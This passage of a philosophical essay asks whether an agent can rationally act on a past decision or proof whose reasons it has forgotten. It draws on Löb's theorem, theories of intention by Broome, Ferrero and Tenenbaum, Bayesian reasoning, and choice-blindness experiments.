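The weakest step in Dogramaci's argument is the one from usefulness to truth. He assumes that people adopted a word whose correct uses are the ones that serve its purpose, but a description can be accurate even when nobody gains by giving it. He also concedes that Joe does not *know* that coffee is healthy, and that other people are right to treat Joe as an unreliable source on the subject. This concession matters more to the owner than Dogramaci's verdict does. If her belief about the market is like Joe's about coffee, it would be wrong to call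 her irrational for holding it, but she could still lose £40,000 by acting on it.

### A theorem whose proof is lost

A remembered proof might seem safer than a remembered article. Suppose an artificial agent reasons in a formal theory T, a fixed set of computer-checkable axioms and rules strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. Last week it proved a statement, φ, then deleted the proof to save space and kept only a record that T proves φ. Today it needs φ itself.

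Even if the record is accurate, the agent needs one more step: if T proves φ, then φ is true. Logicians abbreviate "T proves φ" as □φ, so the step is □φ → φ. It looks too obvious to need an argument. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved a theorem that limits when T can supply one:

**If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.**

T can therefore prove this assurance only for statements that it proves anyway. Suppose T proved "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". By Löb's theorem, T would also prove 0 = 1 and would be inconsistent, so a consistent T cannot prove the assurance for 0 = 1. Since T proves that 0 is not 1, the assurance here amounts to the claim that T never proves 0 = 1, which means that T is consistent. Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem of 1931 had already shown that no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency.

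Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's in a few lines. Suppose T proves □φ → φ but does not prove φ. Then T stays consistent if we add "φ is false" as an axiom. The enlarged theory still proves □φ → φ, and since it also proves that φ is false, it proves that T does not prove φ. It can also prove that if T does not prove φ, then the enlarged theory is consistent. It therefore proves its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out for a consistent theory. So T must prove φ.

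If the agent's record is right, T proves φ, and therefore also proves the assurance □φ → φ, since a conditional follows from its second half. This doesn't help an agent that has lost the proof of φ. Löb's argument turns any proof of the assurance into a proof of φ, so to prove the assurance the agent would in effect have to prove φ again.

The agent could search for the proof again. If the record is right, a search through all proofs in order of length must succeed eventually, but perhaps not in the time available. Keeping a copy of the proof is quicker, provided that the agent works through its steps and so arrives at φ. If the agent passes the copy to a separate checker and keeps only the verdict that the proof is valid, it again has a record that T proves φ, and still needs the step from that record to φ.

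The agent could also move to a stronger theory by adding the axiom □φ → φ to T for every statement φ. The stronger theory can then prove φ directly from the record that T proved it. But Löb's theorem applies to the stronger theory as well, so if the agent loses a proof that used the new axioms, it needs a still stronger theory. The agent also cannot show in T that the new axioms are safe, and adding such axioms makes some consistent theories inconsistent. For example, if T is consistent, Gödel's theorem implies that it stays consistent when we add the false axiom "T is inconsistent". The resulting theory proves that it is inconsistent, meaning that it proves 0 = 1. If we then add axioms stating that whatever this theory proves is true, we can derive 0 = 1.

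Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff raised this difficulty about artificial agents in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). They consider an agent that builds a successor and wants to prove that the successor's conclusions will be true. In the simplest version, it can do so only if the successor reasons in a weaker theory, so each generation has to be weaker than the last. They do not make this claim about memory, but it can be inferred from the shared logic. An agent that relies on proofs by its earlier self needs the same assurance, except that the later self needs the stronger theory. A finite stock of added assurances runs out as successors give them up, whereas a forgetful agent can keep adding more, each time with a new unproved assumption.

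Finally, the agent can treat φ as probable rather than certain. If it is 99 per cent sure that the record is accurate and that T proves only truths, it can be at least 99 per cent sure of φ. The risk of error grows as it relies on more such results. With twenty lost proofs, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of error, the probability that all twenty results are true is about 82 per cent. Mathematicians similarly use theorems they could not prove again without help, and trust axioms that cannot prove their own consistency. Löb's theorem limits what T can prove, but it can be reasonable to believe things that T cannot prove.

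The obstacle also depends on what the agent has stored. If it had kept φ itself on a list of established statements, it could have used φ as the next line of its reasoning, as Burge's reasoner uses line three at line forty, without needing □φ → φ. An agent with only a record of having proved φ is more like the owner with her signed note from March, who still has to reach a conclusion of her own. But an agent that stores φ itself will reason from a corrupted entry as readily as from a sound one, and it still cannot prove in T that whatever it has proved and stored is true.

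### Where intentions differ from beliefs

Unlike a stored theorem, which cannot stop being true, the owner's decision may have been right in March and wrong by September without any error on her part, as it was for the owner near the new railway station. Even if memory preserved all the support her decision ever had, she would still need to know that no defeater had arisen since.

Sally can suspend judgement about broccoli, or be 80 per cent confident in her belief. The owner can also be 80 per cent confident that selling is right, but she has to either sell the house or stay in it. If she puts off the decision, she stays for now, which is one of the options she was deciding between.

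A person can reasonably choose between two equally good options, but should not believe either of two incompatible claims when the evidence for them is evenly balanced. Someone who finds two flats equally good can reasonably pick either, and should pick one if she wants somewhere to live. If she later forgets why she picked it, she cannot infer that it was the better flat, because she may have picked it without any reason to prefer it and without making a mistake.

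An intention can also change the facts that bear on it. Joe's belief about coffee doesn't make coffee healthy, but other people have made plans based on the owner's decision to sell. If she stays, she wastes their effort and may lose a deposit. Even if her decision in March rested on wishful thinking as bad as Joe's, selling may have become the better choice by September.

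## Why a past decision might still bind when its reasons are gone

The brother's van and the landlord's deposit give the owner reasons to sell. They would give her the same reasons if everyone had misheard her in March, so they don't show that her decision itself gives her one. It is hard to see how the decision could give her a reason, and just as hard to see why she should follow it if it doesn't.

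Suppose a decision does add a reason. Say the considerations in March favoured staying by 10 points to 9, but the owner added them up wrongly and decided to sell. If her decision is worth 2 points, selling now leads 11 to 10, so her mistaken decision has made selling the better choice. Bratman calls this bootstrapping, which means creating a reason to do something merely by deciding to do it. If decisions worked like this, people could justify bad choices just by making them.

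Now suppose that deciding to do something adds no reason to do it. The case for selling is then the same as if she had never decided, and in September she can't remember any reason to sell. If she goes ahead, she seems to be selling her house for no reason.

In *Extended Agency and the Problem of Diachronic Autonomy*, Nefsky and Tenenbaum discuss two philosophers who accept that decisions create reasons. David Velleman argues that a person can control her later conduct without making a puppet of her later self only if her decisions give that later self reasons. Sarah Paul describes one such reason. Someone who finds two lunch places equally attractive decides on one, then goes to the other at noon. She loses nothing directly, but she has learned that her decisions don't settle what she will do. She will find it harder to rely on them when she needs to resist a temptation or cooperate with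 somebody, so she has a reason to stick to what she decides.

On Paul's account, the owner has some reason to sell, however she reached her decision. Nefsky and Tenenbaum object that this is the wrong reason. She decided to sell because of something about prices, rents or her finances, but would now be selling partly to maintain her faith in her own decisions. They add that people can coerce others by giving them reasons, as a robber does by threatening someone for money, so a reason her earlier self gave her would not explain how she acts freely now. Paul's reason may still be genuine, but it is too weak for a case like this. Staying in practice at keeping decisions might be reason enough to stick with a choice of where to have lunch, but it does not justify risking £40,000.

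### A requirement to keep an intention or think again

John Broome holds that a decision can bind without adding a reason. Ferrero explains Broome's idea with an example about beliefs. If q follows immediately from p, someone who believes p but not q has made a mistake. But her belief in p is not a reason to believe q, because p may be false, in which case she should give up p. Rationality requires only that she not believe p without believing q, and she can satisfy that requirement either by giving up p or by coming to believe q.

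In *Rationality through Reasoning* (2013), Broome states a similar requirement for intentions over time. If a person intends to do something, and no "cancelling event" occurs before some later time, rationality requires that at the later time she either still intends to do it or considers whether to do it. Broome lists four cancelling events: she dies, she comes to believe that she has already done it, she comes to believe that it is impossible, or she considers whether to do it. Del Corral quotes and criticises this requirement in *Diachronic Requirements on Practical Commitments* (2015).

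Broome allows for reconsidering in order to prevent bootstrapping. Without that option, rationality would require the owner to intend to sell in September simply because she intended it in March and nothing had cancelled the intention. She could not escape this requirement, because she can't change what she intended in March. Broome also holds that people have reason to do what rationality requires of them, so her decision in March would have given her a reason in September. If she can also meet the requirement by reconsidering, no such reason follows.

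The owner meets Broome's requirement if she sells without rethinking, and also if she reopens the question and decides to stay. The requirement doesn't depend on her reasons, so forgetting them makes no difference. She would breach it only if she forgot the intention itself and September passed without her thinking of selling. Broome can therefore explain why carrying on isn't irrational, but not why it would be any better than thinking again.

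Del Corral doubts that even forgetting an intention is irrational. In her example, someone decides in the morning to watch the last episode of *Breaking Bad* that night, then slips on the way to work, hits their head and forgets the decision. The forgetting happened to this person. Rationality might require precautions against forgetting, such as an alarm or a note, but it can't require people not to forget. A defender of Broome could answer that the requirement describes a fully rational mind, and that people can fall short of that without being to blame.

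Forgotten beliefs are more relevant to the owner's case, since she has kept her intention but forgotten what she knew about prices and rents. Tenenbaum, in *Minimalism about Intention*, points out that people forget old phone numbers and security codes, and that a mind would work worse if it remembered them. He adds that Broome, as he understands him, once counted forgetting a belief as a failure of rationality but no longer does. On that earlier view, the owner would have been irrational in forgetting her reasons, whatever she then did about the house.

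Del Corral also finds a loop in Broome's formula, because considering appears in it twice, as an event that cancels the requirement and as a way of meeting it. She proposes a simpler requirement: if you intend to do something at a certain time, then at that time you try to do it. People can escape it by deciding not to do the thing, but not just by considering whether to. Suppose the owner starts to reconsider selling, but the telephone rings before she reaches a conclusion. Broome allows her to drop her intention for good once she has begun to consider. Del Corral thinks the owner has only suspended it and is still committed to selling after the call. An owner who has forgotten her reasons may often be in this position, because she can start to reconsider but lacks the information she needs to finish.

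Ferrero objects that Broome does not explain where the requirement comes from. If people may repudiate a decision whenever they like without being irrational, it is unclear why it should bind them until they do. Broome's answer is partly causal. People usually keep an intention until they carry it out, and without this tendency they could never complete anything that takes time. Ferrero replies that this makes a decision like a lit fuse. The owner lights it in March and then only has to leave it burning, so she could sell in September without using any judgement then. Broome could instead say that it is inconsistent to leave a decision standing without carrying it out, but he would then have to explain what the inconsistency is.

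Altner (2021), in *A counterfactual account of diachronic structural rationality*, argues that Broome demands too little. People sometimes cannot rank one option as better than, worse than or equal to another, perhaps when choosing between two very different careers. Altner thinks people can settle such choices by an act of will, and that Broome cannot explain how. Someone who had chosen one career could reopen the question every morning without violating Broome's requirement.

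Altner proposes that a person should reconsider in light of new information if and only if that information would have changed her overall assessment when she first deliberated. This rule makes intentions more stable, but the owner cannot always apply it because she no longer knows what her assessment in March depended on.

Nefsky and Tenenbaum quote a requirement of Bratman's that raises a similar difficulty. Roughly, if a person intends to do something and remains confident that her grounds support it, she ought to do it when the time comes. The owner can meet the confidence condition in September if she only has to be confident that her grounds were good, whatever they were. But if she has to see how they support selling, the requirement stopped applying to her when she forgot them.

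### A reason not to weigh the reasons again

Ferrero thinks a decision does give a special kind of reason. He takes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz the idea of an exclusionary reason, which is a reason to set aside certain other reasons. For example, a legitimate command gives people a reason to obey and a reason not to weigh the merits for themselves. Ferrero thinks the owner's decision similarly gives her a reason to sell and a reason to disregard everything else that bears on selling.

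He argues that this avoids bootstrapping because the decision stands in for the weighing she did in March and adds nothing to it. If the considerations favoured staying by 10 to 9 but she misread them and decided to sell, her decision is a wrong record of the result and doesn't raise the score for selling to 11. Unlike an ordinary reason, the decision also doesn't have to be outweighed. She can set it aside if she suspects that she decided badly or misremembers what she decided.

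Ferrero holds that the decision gives her a valid reason only under four conditions. She must not have been irrational or weak-willed when she made it. Her conditions for deliberating must not have improved since then. She must have decided from the standpoint of what she cares about now. And she must be able to reasonably expect that she would reach the same conclusion if she deliberated again in conditions as good as those in March.

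Whether the owner can meet the last condition depends on what "afresh" means. Ferrero counts time and information among the conditions of deliberation, so he means deliberating with evidence as good as she had in March, and without any tiredness or nerves that affect her now. If "afresh" meant using only what she has in September, she would be deliberating for an evening without her figures, and might reach no conclusion or talk herself into staying because she likes the garden. Most people who had forgotten their reasons would then fail the condition, although they have the most use for their earlier decisions.

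Ferrero requires the imagined deliberation to be free from defects of rationality. Without this requirement, the condition may look too easy to meet once the evidence is restored, because the owner, with the same figures and concerns, would presumably repeat her conclusion even if it was wrong. Ferrero adds the requirement because he accepts Edward Hinchman's criticism of views on which a decision has authority merely because it predicts what the person would decide again, faults included. The owner therefore has to expect that sound thinking about the March evidence would lead her to sell.

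She can't check this by going through the evidence, but she can still have reason to expect it. She remembers two weeks of study, she knows she is usually careful with money, and she has seen no sign that anything went wrong. So an agent without the original evidence can meet Ferrero's condition if she knows enough about how she deliberates to have some idea of how reliable she was.

She has more trouble telling whether her conditions have improved, because by September she has lost her figures but has six more months of news. Ferrero says she should set the decision aside if her conditions are now better overall, but can disregard improvements that would not affect her conclusion. If she has forgotten why she reached that conclusion, she often can't tell which improvements she can disregard.

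Some decisions also take account of news that is still to come. Ferrero points out that people often stop deliberating before they have considered everything, and that news they had already allowed for need not undermine the decision. Suppose the owner knew in March that the council would publish a transport plan in July, and chose not to wait for it. If she has forgotten this too, the plan will look to her like something she overlooked.

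The owner may also have forgotten that neither option was better, as someone might after picking one of two equally good flats. Ferrero describes a driver with two equally good routes to a party and a friend to collect on the way. The driver can switch routes as often as he likes until he tells the friend where to wait. After that, he should keep to the route because the friend is relying on it. Ferrero concludes that a decision between equally good options has no authority of its own over later conduct. Even if the owner mistakes such a decision for a judgement that one option was better, she loses nothing by selling as long as the options remain equal.

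Nefsky and Tenenbaum object that Ferrero makes following one's own decision too much like taking an expert's advice. In their example, someone decides at breakfast to have an avocado burrito for lunch, and at noon she walks over and orders one. By noon she is probably in a better position to know what she would enjoy, and she knows that she often changes her mind about lunch, so she seems to fail two of Ferrero's conditions. Yet her action is still fully free. She would also do nothing wrong by reconsidering on the way, since that might only keep her from humming a tune.

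This is a good objection to Ferrero's view as an account of every decision, but it is weaker in the house case. In March the owner had evidence she no longer has, and more time to study it than she has now. Nefsky and Tenenbaum also allow that some people treat a past decision as something like expert advice. They imagine someone who decides to take up Tai Chi, is immediately knocked out by a baseball, and wakes without the intention or any memory of forming it. If she later remembers the decision but none of her reasons, and signs up because of that memory alone, she is relying on her earlier self much as she would rely on an expert. An owner who has lost her intention and finds her signed note is in the same position.

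### Keeping an entitlement and acting for a forgotten reason

Ferrero expects the owner to have grounds for trusting her earlier deliberation. Heeney (2019), in *Diachronic agency and practical entitlement*, makes a claim about decisions that resembles Burge's claim about remembered proofs. Heeney holds that a person who rationally decides to do something is entitled to do it at the appointed time, because the sequence from deliberation to action preserves the warrant it began with. The entitlement is not a new reason that comes from having decided.

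If the owner decided rationally in March, she may therefore sell in September without being able to say why. This offers a way out of the dilemma. Her decision creates no new reason, but she isn't selling without any reason, because selling still has the support it had in March.

As with beliefs, the owner can't tell from her present state of mind whether she has this entitlement, and a decision can also become outdated in six months. One could reply that an entitlement lasts until a defeater appears, and that nobody has to rule out every possible defeater before acting. This is reasonable for someone who would recognise a defeater, but the owner may not recognise one.

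Even if she is entitled to sell, we can still ask what her reason for selling is. Philosophers usually hold that a reason explains what someone does only if she has that reason herself. Roth (2017), in *Entitlement to Reasons for Action*, argues that people sometimes act for reasons they don't themselves have. A man decides to move a sofa so that a new fridge can get past, and later pushes it across the room while daydreaming. He is still moving it to make way for the fridge. It would be odd to give his decision as the reason, because anyone who asked would then want to know why he had made it. Whether he has moved the sofa far enough also depends on the fridge, so if it won't fit past, he has to push again.

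Another of Roth's examples is closer to the owner's situation. A man walks down the corridor to collect a printout, forgets on arrival what he came for, and chats to a colleague instead. His reason for the walk was still to collect the printout, even though he can no longer say so. Roth calls the man's relation to this reason "entitlement" and sketches a historical and causal basis for it. The reason led to a decision, which led to the walk, and he does not have to keep the reason in mind throughout.

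On this view, the owner could be selling in order to pay off a debt by October without knowing it. Roth is concerned with what explains an action, not with what justifies it, so this does not settle whether she should sell. It does affect whether she succeeds, because if she takes the higher offer and the sale goes through in November, she has unknowingly failed at what she set out to do. Roth accepts that a standard cannot guide someone who has forgotten it, but thinks it can still apply to what she does.

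His examples are easier than hers because they involve short, simple acts. Over six months, the owner could have acquired a new reason without noticing. Suppose she now believes she is selling because of the stairs, and this belief keeps her pursuing the sale. The debt explains why she decided to sell, but it is less clear that it still explains why she is selling.

Roth also describes a driver who doesn't know the route and turns left when his navigator tells him to. He turns for the navigator's reason, and he can ask what it is. The owner can look up her earlier reason in much the same way, but only if she kept her March notes.

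### Trusting an earlier self

In *Narrative and the Stability of Intention*, Hinchman points out that people seem to claim a lot of authority when they form an intention. By deciding in March to sell in September, the owner makes selling then rational from her own point of view, even if she would change her mind if she deliberated again. Suppose she knows that if she thought about it for an evening, she would decide to stay because she has grown fond of the kitchen. If she does think it over and decides to stay, the March decision loses its authority. Hinchman holds that until then, she is not in error if she follows it.

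Hinchman explains this authority in terms of trust. *What on Earth Was I Thinking?* starts from Bratman's view that people can't form an intention if they expect that they would regret carrying it out and wouldn't regret abandoning it. Hinchman focuses on regret about having trusted the intention, rather than disappointment with the results. If a person imagines looking back after the plan is over and can't make sense of having relied on her intention, she can't form it, or knowingly keep it, without confusion or irrationality. This explains why the aunt's offer of £5,000 is such a poor basis for a plan. Once the money was in the bank, the owner would look back on the sale and wonder how she could have let that intention guide her.

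The future self who looks back on a decision need not be the person the agent expects to become. Hinchman imagines someone who is about to join a cult that will make her hate her parents, and plans to spend a loving week with them first. She expects to regret the week, but she can still plan it, because the regret will come from values she now has no reason to respect.

The owner who studied the market for two weeks passes Hinchman's test. She can imagine that at Christmas, with her reasons still forgotten, she will look back and understand why she relied on a decision she had made with much more time and information. She would probably fail it if all she remembered was deciding at a party after several glasses of wine.

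Ferrero objected to an earlier version of Hinchman's view, arguing that trust alone does not explain what makes an earlier self trustworthy. Hinchman's account of regret partly answers this, because it implies that the owner should not rely on an intention if she can foresee that she would fairly regret her trust. But to make sense of that trust, she can only point to her two weeks of study and her usual care with money, which are the grounds Ferrero would ask for. A plan can also pass Hinchman's test without being a good one. Hinchman argues that an unwilling drug addict can form a rationally stable plan to buy drugs, even though he has resolved to give them up.

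### Whether there is anything to explain

Nefsky and Tenenbaum think that much of this debate addresses a problem that does not exist. Other philosophers ask how the owner can act freely in September if her earlier self has already decided for her. This sounds troubling only if her earlier self is somebody else, but she could not have decided in March what to do in September, in the ordinary sense, unless she was the same agent at both times. When she sells, she is therefore carrying out her own freely formed intention, which is no more mysterious than deciding to stand up and then standing up.

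On Nefsky and Tenenbaum's view, if the owner's intention has lasted since March, she is as free as ever when she sells, whether or not she remembers her reasons. They conclude only that special reasons or requirements aren't needed to explain how people act freely on past decisions, and they leave open whether another argument might support such reasons or requirements. Their argument removes one motive for theories like Ferrero's, but the owner may still wonder whether selling is reasonable, since people can freely do foolish things.

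Tenenbaum, a minimalist about intention, argues that intentions for the future create no rational requirements of their own. On his view, these requirements come from what people are already doing and from their judgements about what they should do. If the owner judges that she should sell, and she needs an agent to do so, that judgement already requires her to find one.

Tenenbaum discusses a driver who intends to turn left at a fork where both branches are equally good. If he turns right instead, either because he forgot his intention or for no particular reason, he isn't irrational, because he reaches his destination just as well. Intentions can still settle what people do because people usually keep them and act on them. If the driver's intention lasts, so does whatever justified it, other things being equal, and he can turn left without stopping to think while other cars wait behind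 him. But his reasons only ever permitted him to turn left, so they still don't require it.

On Tenenbaum's view, an owner who decided well in March is probably still justified in selling. If the options were equally good, she may also drop the plan without being irrational.

This tolerance is harder to accept when changing course is expensive. Tenenbaum imagines Larry, who cannot rank a career in professional football above or below staying at home with his children. Larry chooses football, spends $200 on a ball and nets, and drops the plan the next day. This looks foolish. Bratman argues that people who switch like this, with no reason to prefer the new option, lack a unified point of view and so fail to govern themselves over time. Nefsky and Tenenbaum reply that they may be acting each time on the same lasting concerns, which support both options. Tenenbaum thinks Larry only seems irrational.

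In the house case, a minimalist can explain most of what seems wrong with switching by pointing to the van and the deposit, without giving the decision any authority.

### When the forgotten reasoning was careless

Suppose now that the owner spent her two weeks on the question but copied a monthly rent into a column of annual ones and never checked it. The error made staying look much worse than it was, and with the right figure staying would have come out £40,000 ahead. In September she remembers the two weeks and the decision, and nothing makes her suspect a mistake.

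On several of these views, her carelessness makes no difference. Paul would have to say she has the same reason to keep a careless decision as a careful one. Broome can criticise how she reasoned in March, but she meets his persistence requirement by keeping her intention and selling. Nefsky and Tenenbaum would say she acts freely. Roth could still say she is selling for the reason she had in March, though if that reason was to be better off, she will fail.

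Ferrero would deny that her decision gives her a valid reason to sell, because sound deliberation with the same evidence would have led her to stay. But he allows that someone in her position may be justified, from her own point of view, in accepting the decision. She can be criticised for her mistake in March, but not for how she used her judgement in September. Heeney grants an entitlement to people who decide rationally, so if her failure to check made the decision irrational, she has no entitlement to preserve. Tenenbaum thinks that whatever justified an intention lasts as long as the intention does, but little may have justified hers.

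Altner holds that people who anticipate the future well when they deliberate are under more rational pressure to stick to their decisions. The owner's careless sums may therefore weaken the pressure on her, but she has no occasion to reconsider until she learns something that would have made a difference in March. On Hinchman's account, she can keep her intention because relying on it still makes sense to her. If she discovers the mistake after the sale, he would say she can fairly regret having trusted her earlier self only if she could have foreseen in September that her trust would come to look foolish. If her friend at the bank had kept the calculations and one call would have exposed the error, she could fairly regret not ringing.

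Ferrero's verdict seems the best of these because it separates whether the decision supports selling from whether the owner is to blame for following it. He holds that her mistake doesn't justify the sale, but he doesn't blame her in September for missing what she had no reason to suspect. He accepts that people who rely on earlier decisions will sometimes follow bad ones, because to avoid this they would have to check so often that deciding in advance would save them nothing.

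If she remembers in September that she did the sums late at night and never checked them, Ferrero would have her set the decision aside, and on Hinchman's account she could hardly make sense of trusting it. Broome's persistence requirement would still allow her to sell without thinking again, so if doing so is wrong, something other than that requirement must explain why.

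## How confident to be when the reasons cannot be reconstructed

In September, the owner who put the wrong rent in her table and an owner who made no mistake can both remember only that they studied for two weeks and decided to sell. Even if an owner with only these memories is entitled to go ahead, she still has to judge how likely selling is to be the better choice. She can do this by treating her past decision as evidence, as Sally could treat her past belief about broccoli.

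Suppose that when the owner studies a choice between two options for two weeks, she picks the better one 80 per cent of the time, even counting the decisions that later news overturns. If she would otherwise think selling and staying equally likely to be better, remembering that she decided to sell should make her 80 per cent confident that selling is better, even if she remembers none of her reasons.

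The same memory justifies less confidence in an unlikely plan. Suppose only one owner in ten in her position does better by selling. Out of 100 such owners, 10 should sell, and 8 of them decide to. The other 90 should stay, but 18 of them decide to sell. Only 8 of the 26 who decide to sell, or 31 per cent, are right. If her plan would strike most people as odd, she needs more than a memory of having thought hard about it. In the rest of the example, she starts at 80 per cent confidence.

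### Trying to reconstruct the reasons and failing

In September, the owner tries to work out again why she decided to sell. She succeeds if she arrives at a case for selling that seems complete to her. She is more likely to succeed if the plan is right, because she can look up the prices and rents again and they will still support selling. If the plan rested on a mistake, she will probably not make it again. Suppose she succeeds with probability 0.6 if the plan is right and 0.3 if it is wrong.

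She can now use Bayes' rule, the standard rule for changing a probability in the light of new evidence. Imagine 1,000 owners who made decisions like hers. For 800 of them the plan is right, and 480 of these reconstruct their reasons while 320 fail. For the other 200 the plan is wrong, and 60 succeed while 140 fail. Altogether 460 owners fail, and 320 of them have the right plan. As a formula:

P(right, given failure) = (0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.32 / 0.46 ≈ 0.70

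If she fails, her confidence should drop from 80 to about 70 per cent. If she succeeds, it should rise to about 89 per cent, because 480 of the 540 owners who succeed have the right plan.

Now suppose that she has a poor memory and is bad with figures, so that she succeeds with probability 0.10 if the plan is right and 0.05 if it is wrong. She should expect to fail either way. Of the 1,000 owners, 720 fail with the right plan and 190 fail with the wrong one, so an owner who fails should still be about 79 per cent confident. Success would raise her confidence to 89 per cent, as before, but only 90 of the 1,000 owners would succeed.

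In general, let r be the probability of reconstructing the reasons if the plan is right, and w the probability if it is wrong. Failure multiplies the odds that the plan is right by (1 − r)/(1 − w), which is 4/7 for the owner with the better memory and 18/19 for the one with the poor memory. Failure therefore counts against a plan only to the extent that success was more likely if the plan was right. It can even count in a plan's favour, because good decisions sometimes rest on dozens of small facts that nobody could remember, and bad ones on a catchy slogan. If r were 0.3 and w were 0.6, failure would raise her confidence to about 88 per cent, and success would lower it to 67.

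The owner may not know how good her memory is. If she thinks it equally likely that her chances are 0.6 and 0.3 or that they are 0.10 and 0.05, failure should leave her about 76 per cent confident. She could get a better idea by trying to recall her reasons for other decisions from last spring and checking them against any notes she kept. This would test her present abilities, which may have improved or declined since March.

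She should also be careful not to count the same failure several times. If she tries on three evenings and treats each failure as new evidence, her confidence will fall from 80 to 70, then 57, then 43 per cent, and she will conclude that she should probably stay. But whatever made her fail on Monday, such as having lost her figures, will probably make her fail on Tuesday and Wednesday too, so the later failures add little evidence.

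### What a successful reconstruction shows

Suppose instead that the owner is very good at thinking of reasons, and would find a convincing case for selling with probability 0.9 whether the plan is right or wrong. Of the 1,000 owners, 720 with the right plan and 180 with the wrong one would find a case. Finding one is therefore no evidence about whether the plan is right, and she should remain 80 per cent confident, even if she feels much surer.

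Some evidence suggests that people are like this. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements, and often explain their behaviour by whatever cause seems plausible. In one of their studies, shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when the experimenters suggested that it had mattered, nearly all denied it.

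The philosopher Sandis separates the considerations on which a person acts from the psychological causes of the act, though he accepts that people sometimes invent considerations afterward. A shopper who didn't know that an item's position had influenced her might still have reported correctly what she was thinking about. A plan's rationale consists of considerations, so the owner could recover all of hers without learning what made them persuasive. But hidden causes still affect how much she should trust the decision. If she decided to sell mainly because selling was the first option she read about, her considerations were weaker evidence than they seemed.

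Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, call Nisbett and Wilson's article perhaps the most cited in the recent history of consciousness studies, but find no experimental research programme that continues it. One difficulty is that studies like Nisbett and Wilson's reveal a mismatch between people's stated reasons and the actual causes of their choices only across a group. Most of the shoppers they studied must have been wrong about why they chose as they did, but any one of them might have been right.

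Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to catch individuals explaining choices they had not made. They showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. In three of the fifteen trials, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked why the participant had chosen it. Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13 per cent) at the time. Including swaps they reported afterwards raised the total to no more than 26 per cent. Participants did somewhat better with unlimited time to choose, but no better when the two faces looked very different.

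The experimenters call this choice blindness. Three raters who did not know which explanations followed a swap found those explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as the ones for real choices. Some participants cited features that only the substituted face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde woman. These reasons must be confabulated, or made up, perhaps sincerely. Other participants gave reasons that fitted only the face they had picked, such as praising a smile while looking at a solemn face. Their real reasons had survived even though they missed the swap.

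No one could have told a real choice from a substituted one by how confident and detailed these explanations were. If the owner judges her reconstruction by its confidence and detail, her situation is close to the case with 0.9 and 0.9.

Later experiments have found the effect with other kinds of choice, though usually with higher detection rates. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* is the closest to the house case, and its 100 participants detected at most 37.2 per cent of the swaps. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, participants caught 40.5 per cent of 264 altered ratings. In *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, 60 people choosing between photographs of faces detected 34.4 per cent of swaps when the expressions were neutral but only 17.8 per cent when they were sad. The detection rate was highest in *Self-delivered misinformation*,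 where participants corrected 61 per cent of altered questionnaire answers, though 72 per cent of participants left at least one uncorrected. Most of those who made corrections suspected nothing and thought they had misread a statement or marked the wrong end of the scale.

### Whether people know that they are inventing reasons

Some participants may have noticed the swap and not mentioned it. Johansson told the BPS Research Digest that interviews after the first experiment confirmed that people were not just afraid to say that something odd was going on. But in *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, 87 adolescents reported only about a tenth of the changes at the time, and more than half when the experimenters asked later.

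Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) tested this possibility directly in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*. They had 41 people choose between colour photographs and another 23 choose between black-and-white faces. Each person saw eight swaps in thirty trials. At the end, the experimenters told everyone about the swaps and asked them to pick out the altered pairs. Participants had reported somewhat more than half of the swaps at the time. Of the 206 swaps counted as unreported, they picked out 135 afterwards, or 65.5 per cent. Their pupils, which widen with surprise, also widened on average at swaps they did not report.

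The experimenters asked participants why they had kept quiet. Some said they thought they had pressed the wrong key, and others said they took the swaps to be part of the experiment. Ten of those who saw colour photographs never mentioned a swap at the time, and eight of these ten said they had given reasons for the picture on the screen.

Picking out swaps afterwards is an imperfect measure of noticing them at the time, because people can guess and because some pictures are more memorable than others. Participants identified 115 of the 138 unreported swaps of colour photographs but only 20 of the 68 unreported swaps of faces, and those who saw faces also wrongly picked out about two unaltered pairs each. Grassi and colleagues accept that their results may not fully apply to experiments like the original one, because theirs used no conjuring trick. Still, the results give good reason to think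 that the original detection rates overstate how confused people are about their choices.

The criticism weakens the evidence that people believe the reasons they invent, but not the evidence that they can invent reasons for choices they never made. The eight participants who explained the wrong picture did so despite noticing that something was wrong. Whether people believe their inventions matters more to the owner, because she would be inventing reasons for herself. If she knows that she is making up a case for selling as she goes along, she will not mistake it for a memory.

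The owner also differs from the participants in ways that could make her more or less reliable. She cares about her house and would surely notice if somebody told her in September that she had decided to stay. Grassi and colleagues cite an experiment in which children choosing between familiar chocolate brands detected about 85 per cent of swaps. But the owner remembers her decision and has forgotten only her reasons, over six months rather than a few seconds, so she is closer to the Irish voters whose stated reasons changed over a year.

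She can roughly gauge how easily she invents reasons by trying to explain the opposite decision. If she can build an equally convincing case for staying, her case for selling shows little. If she keeps finding facts that don't fit the case for staying, such as a rent much lower than the cost of keeping the house, her case for selling means more.

Looking for reasons she can check also helps. Suppose she comes up with "prices will fall by winter", which she might have invented whether or not the plan is right. She looks up the current forecasts. If she is twice as likely to find forecasts of a fall when selling is right as when it is wrong, finding them should raise her confidence from 80 to 89 per cent, whether or not she had the same reason in March.

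Bortolotti, in *The Epistemic Benefits of Reason Giving*, defends a similar use of reasons found after the fact. A person who cannot trace how her attitude formed may still work out what best supports it, and so gain some control over it. Bortolotti adds that this does not guarantee that the attitude is rational or stable, or that the person has found its cause. By that standard, it could be worthwhile for the owner to build a new case for selling, as long as she did not treat it as a memory of the old one.

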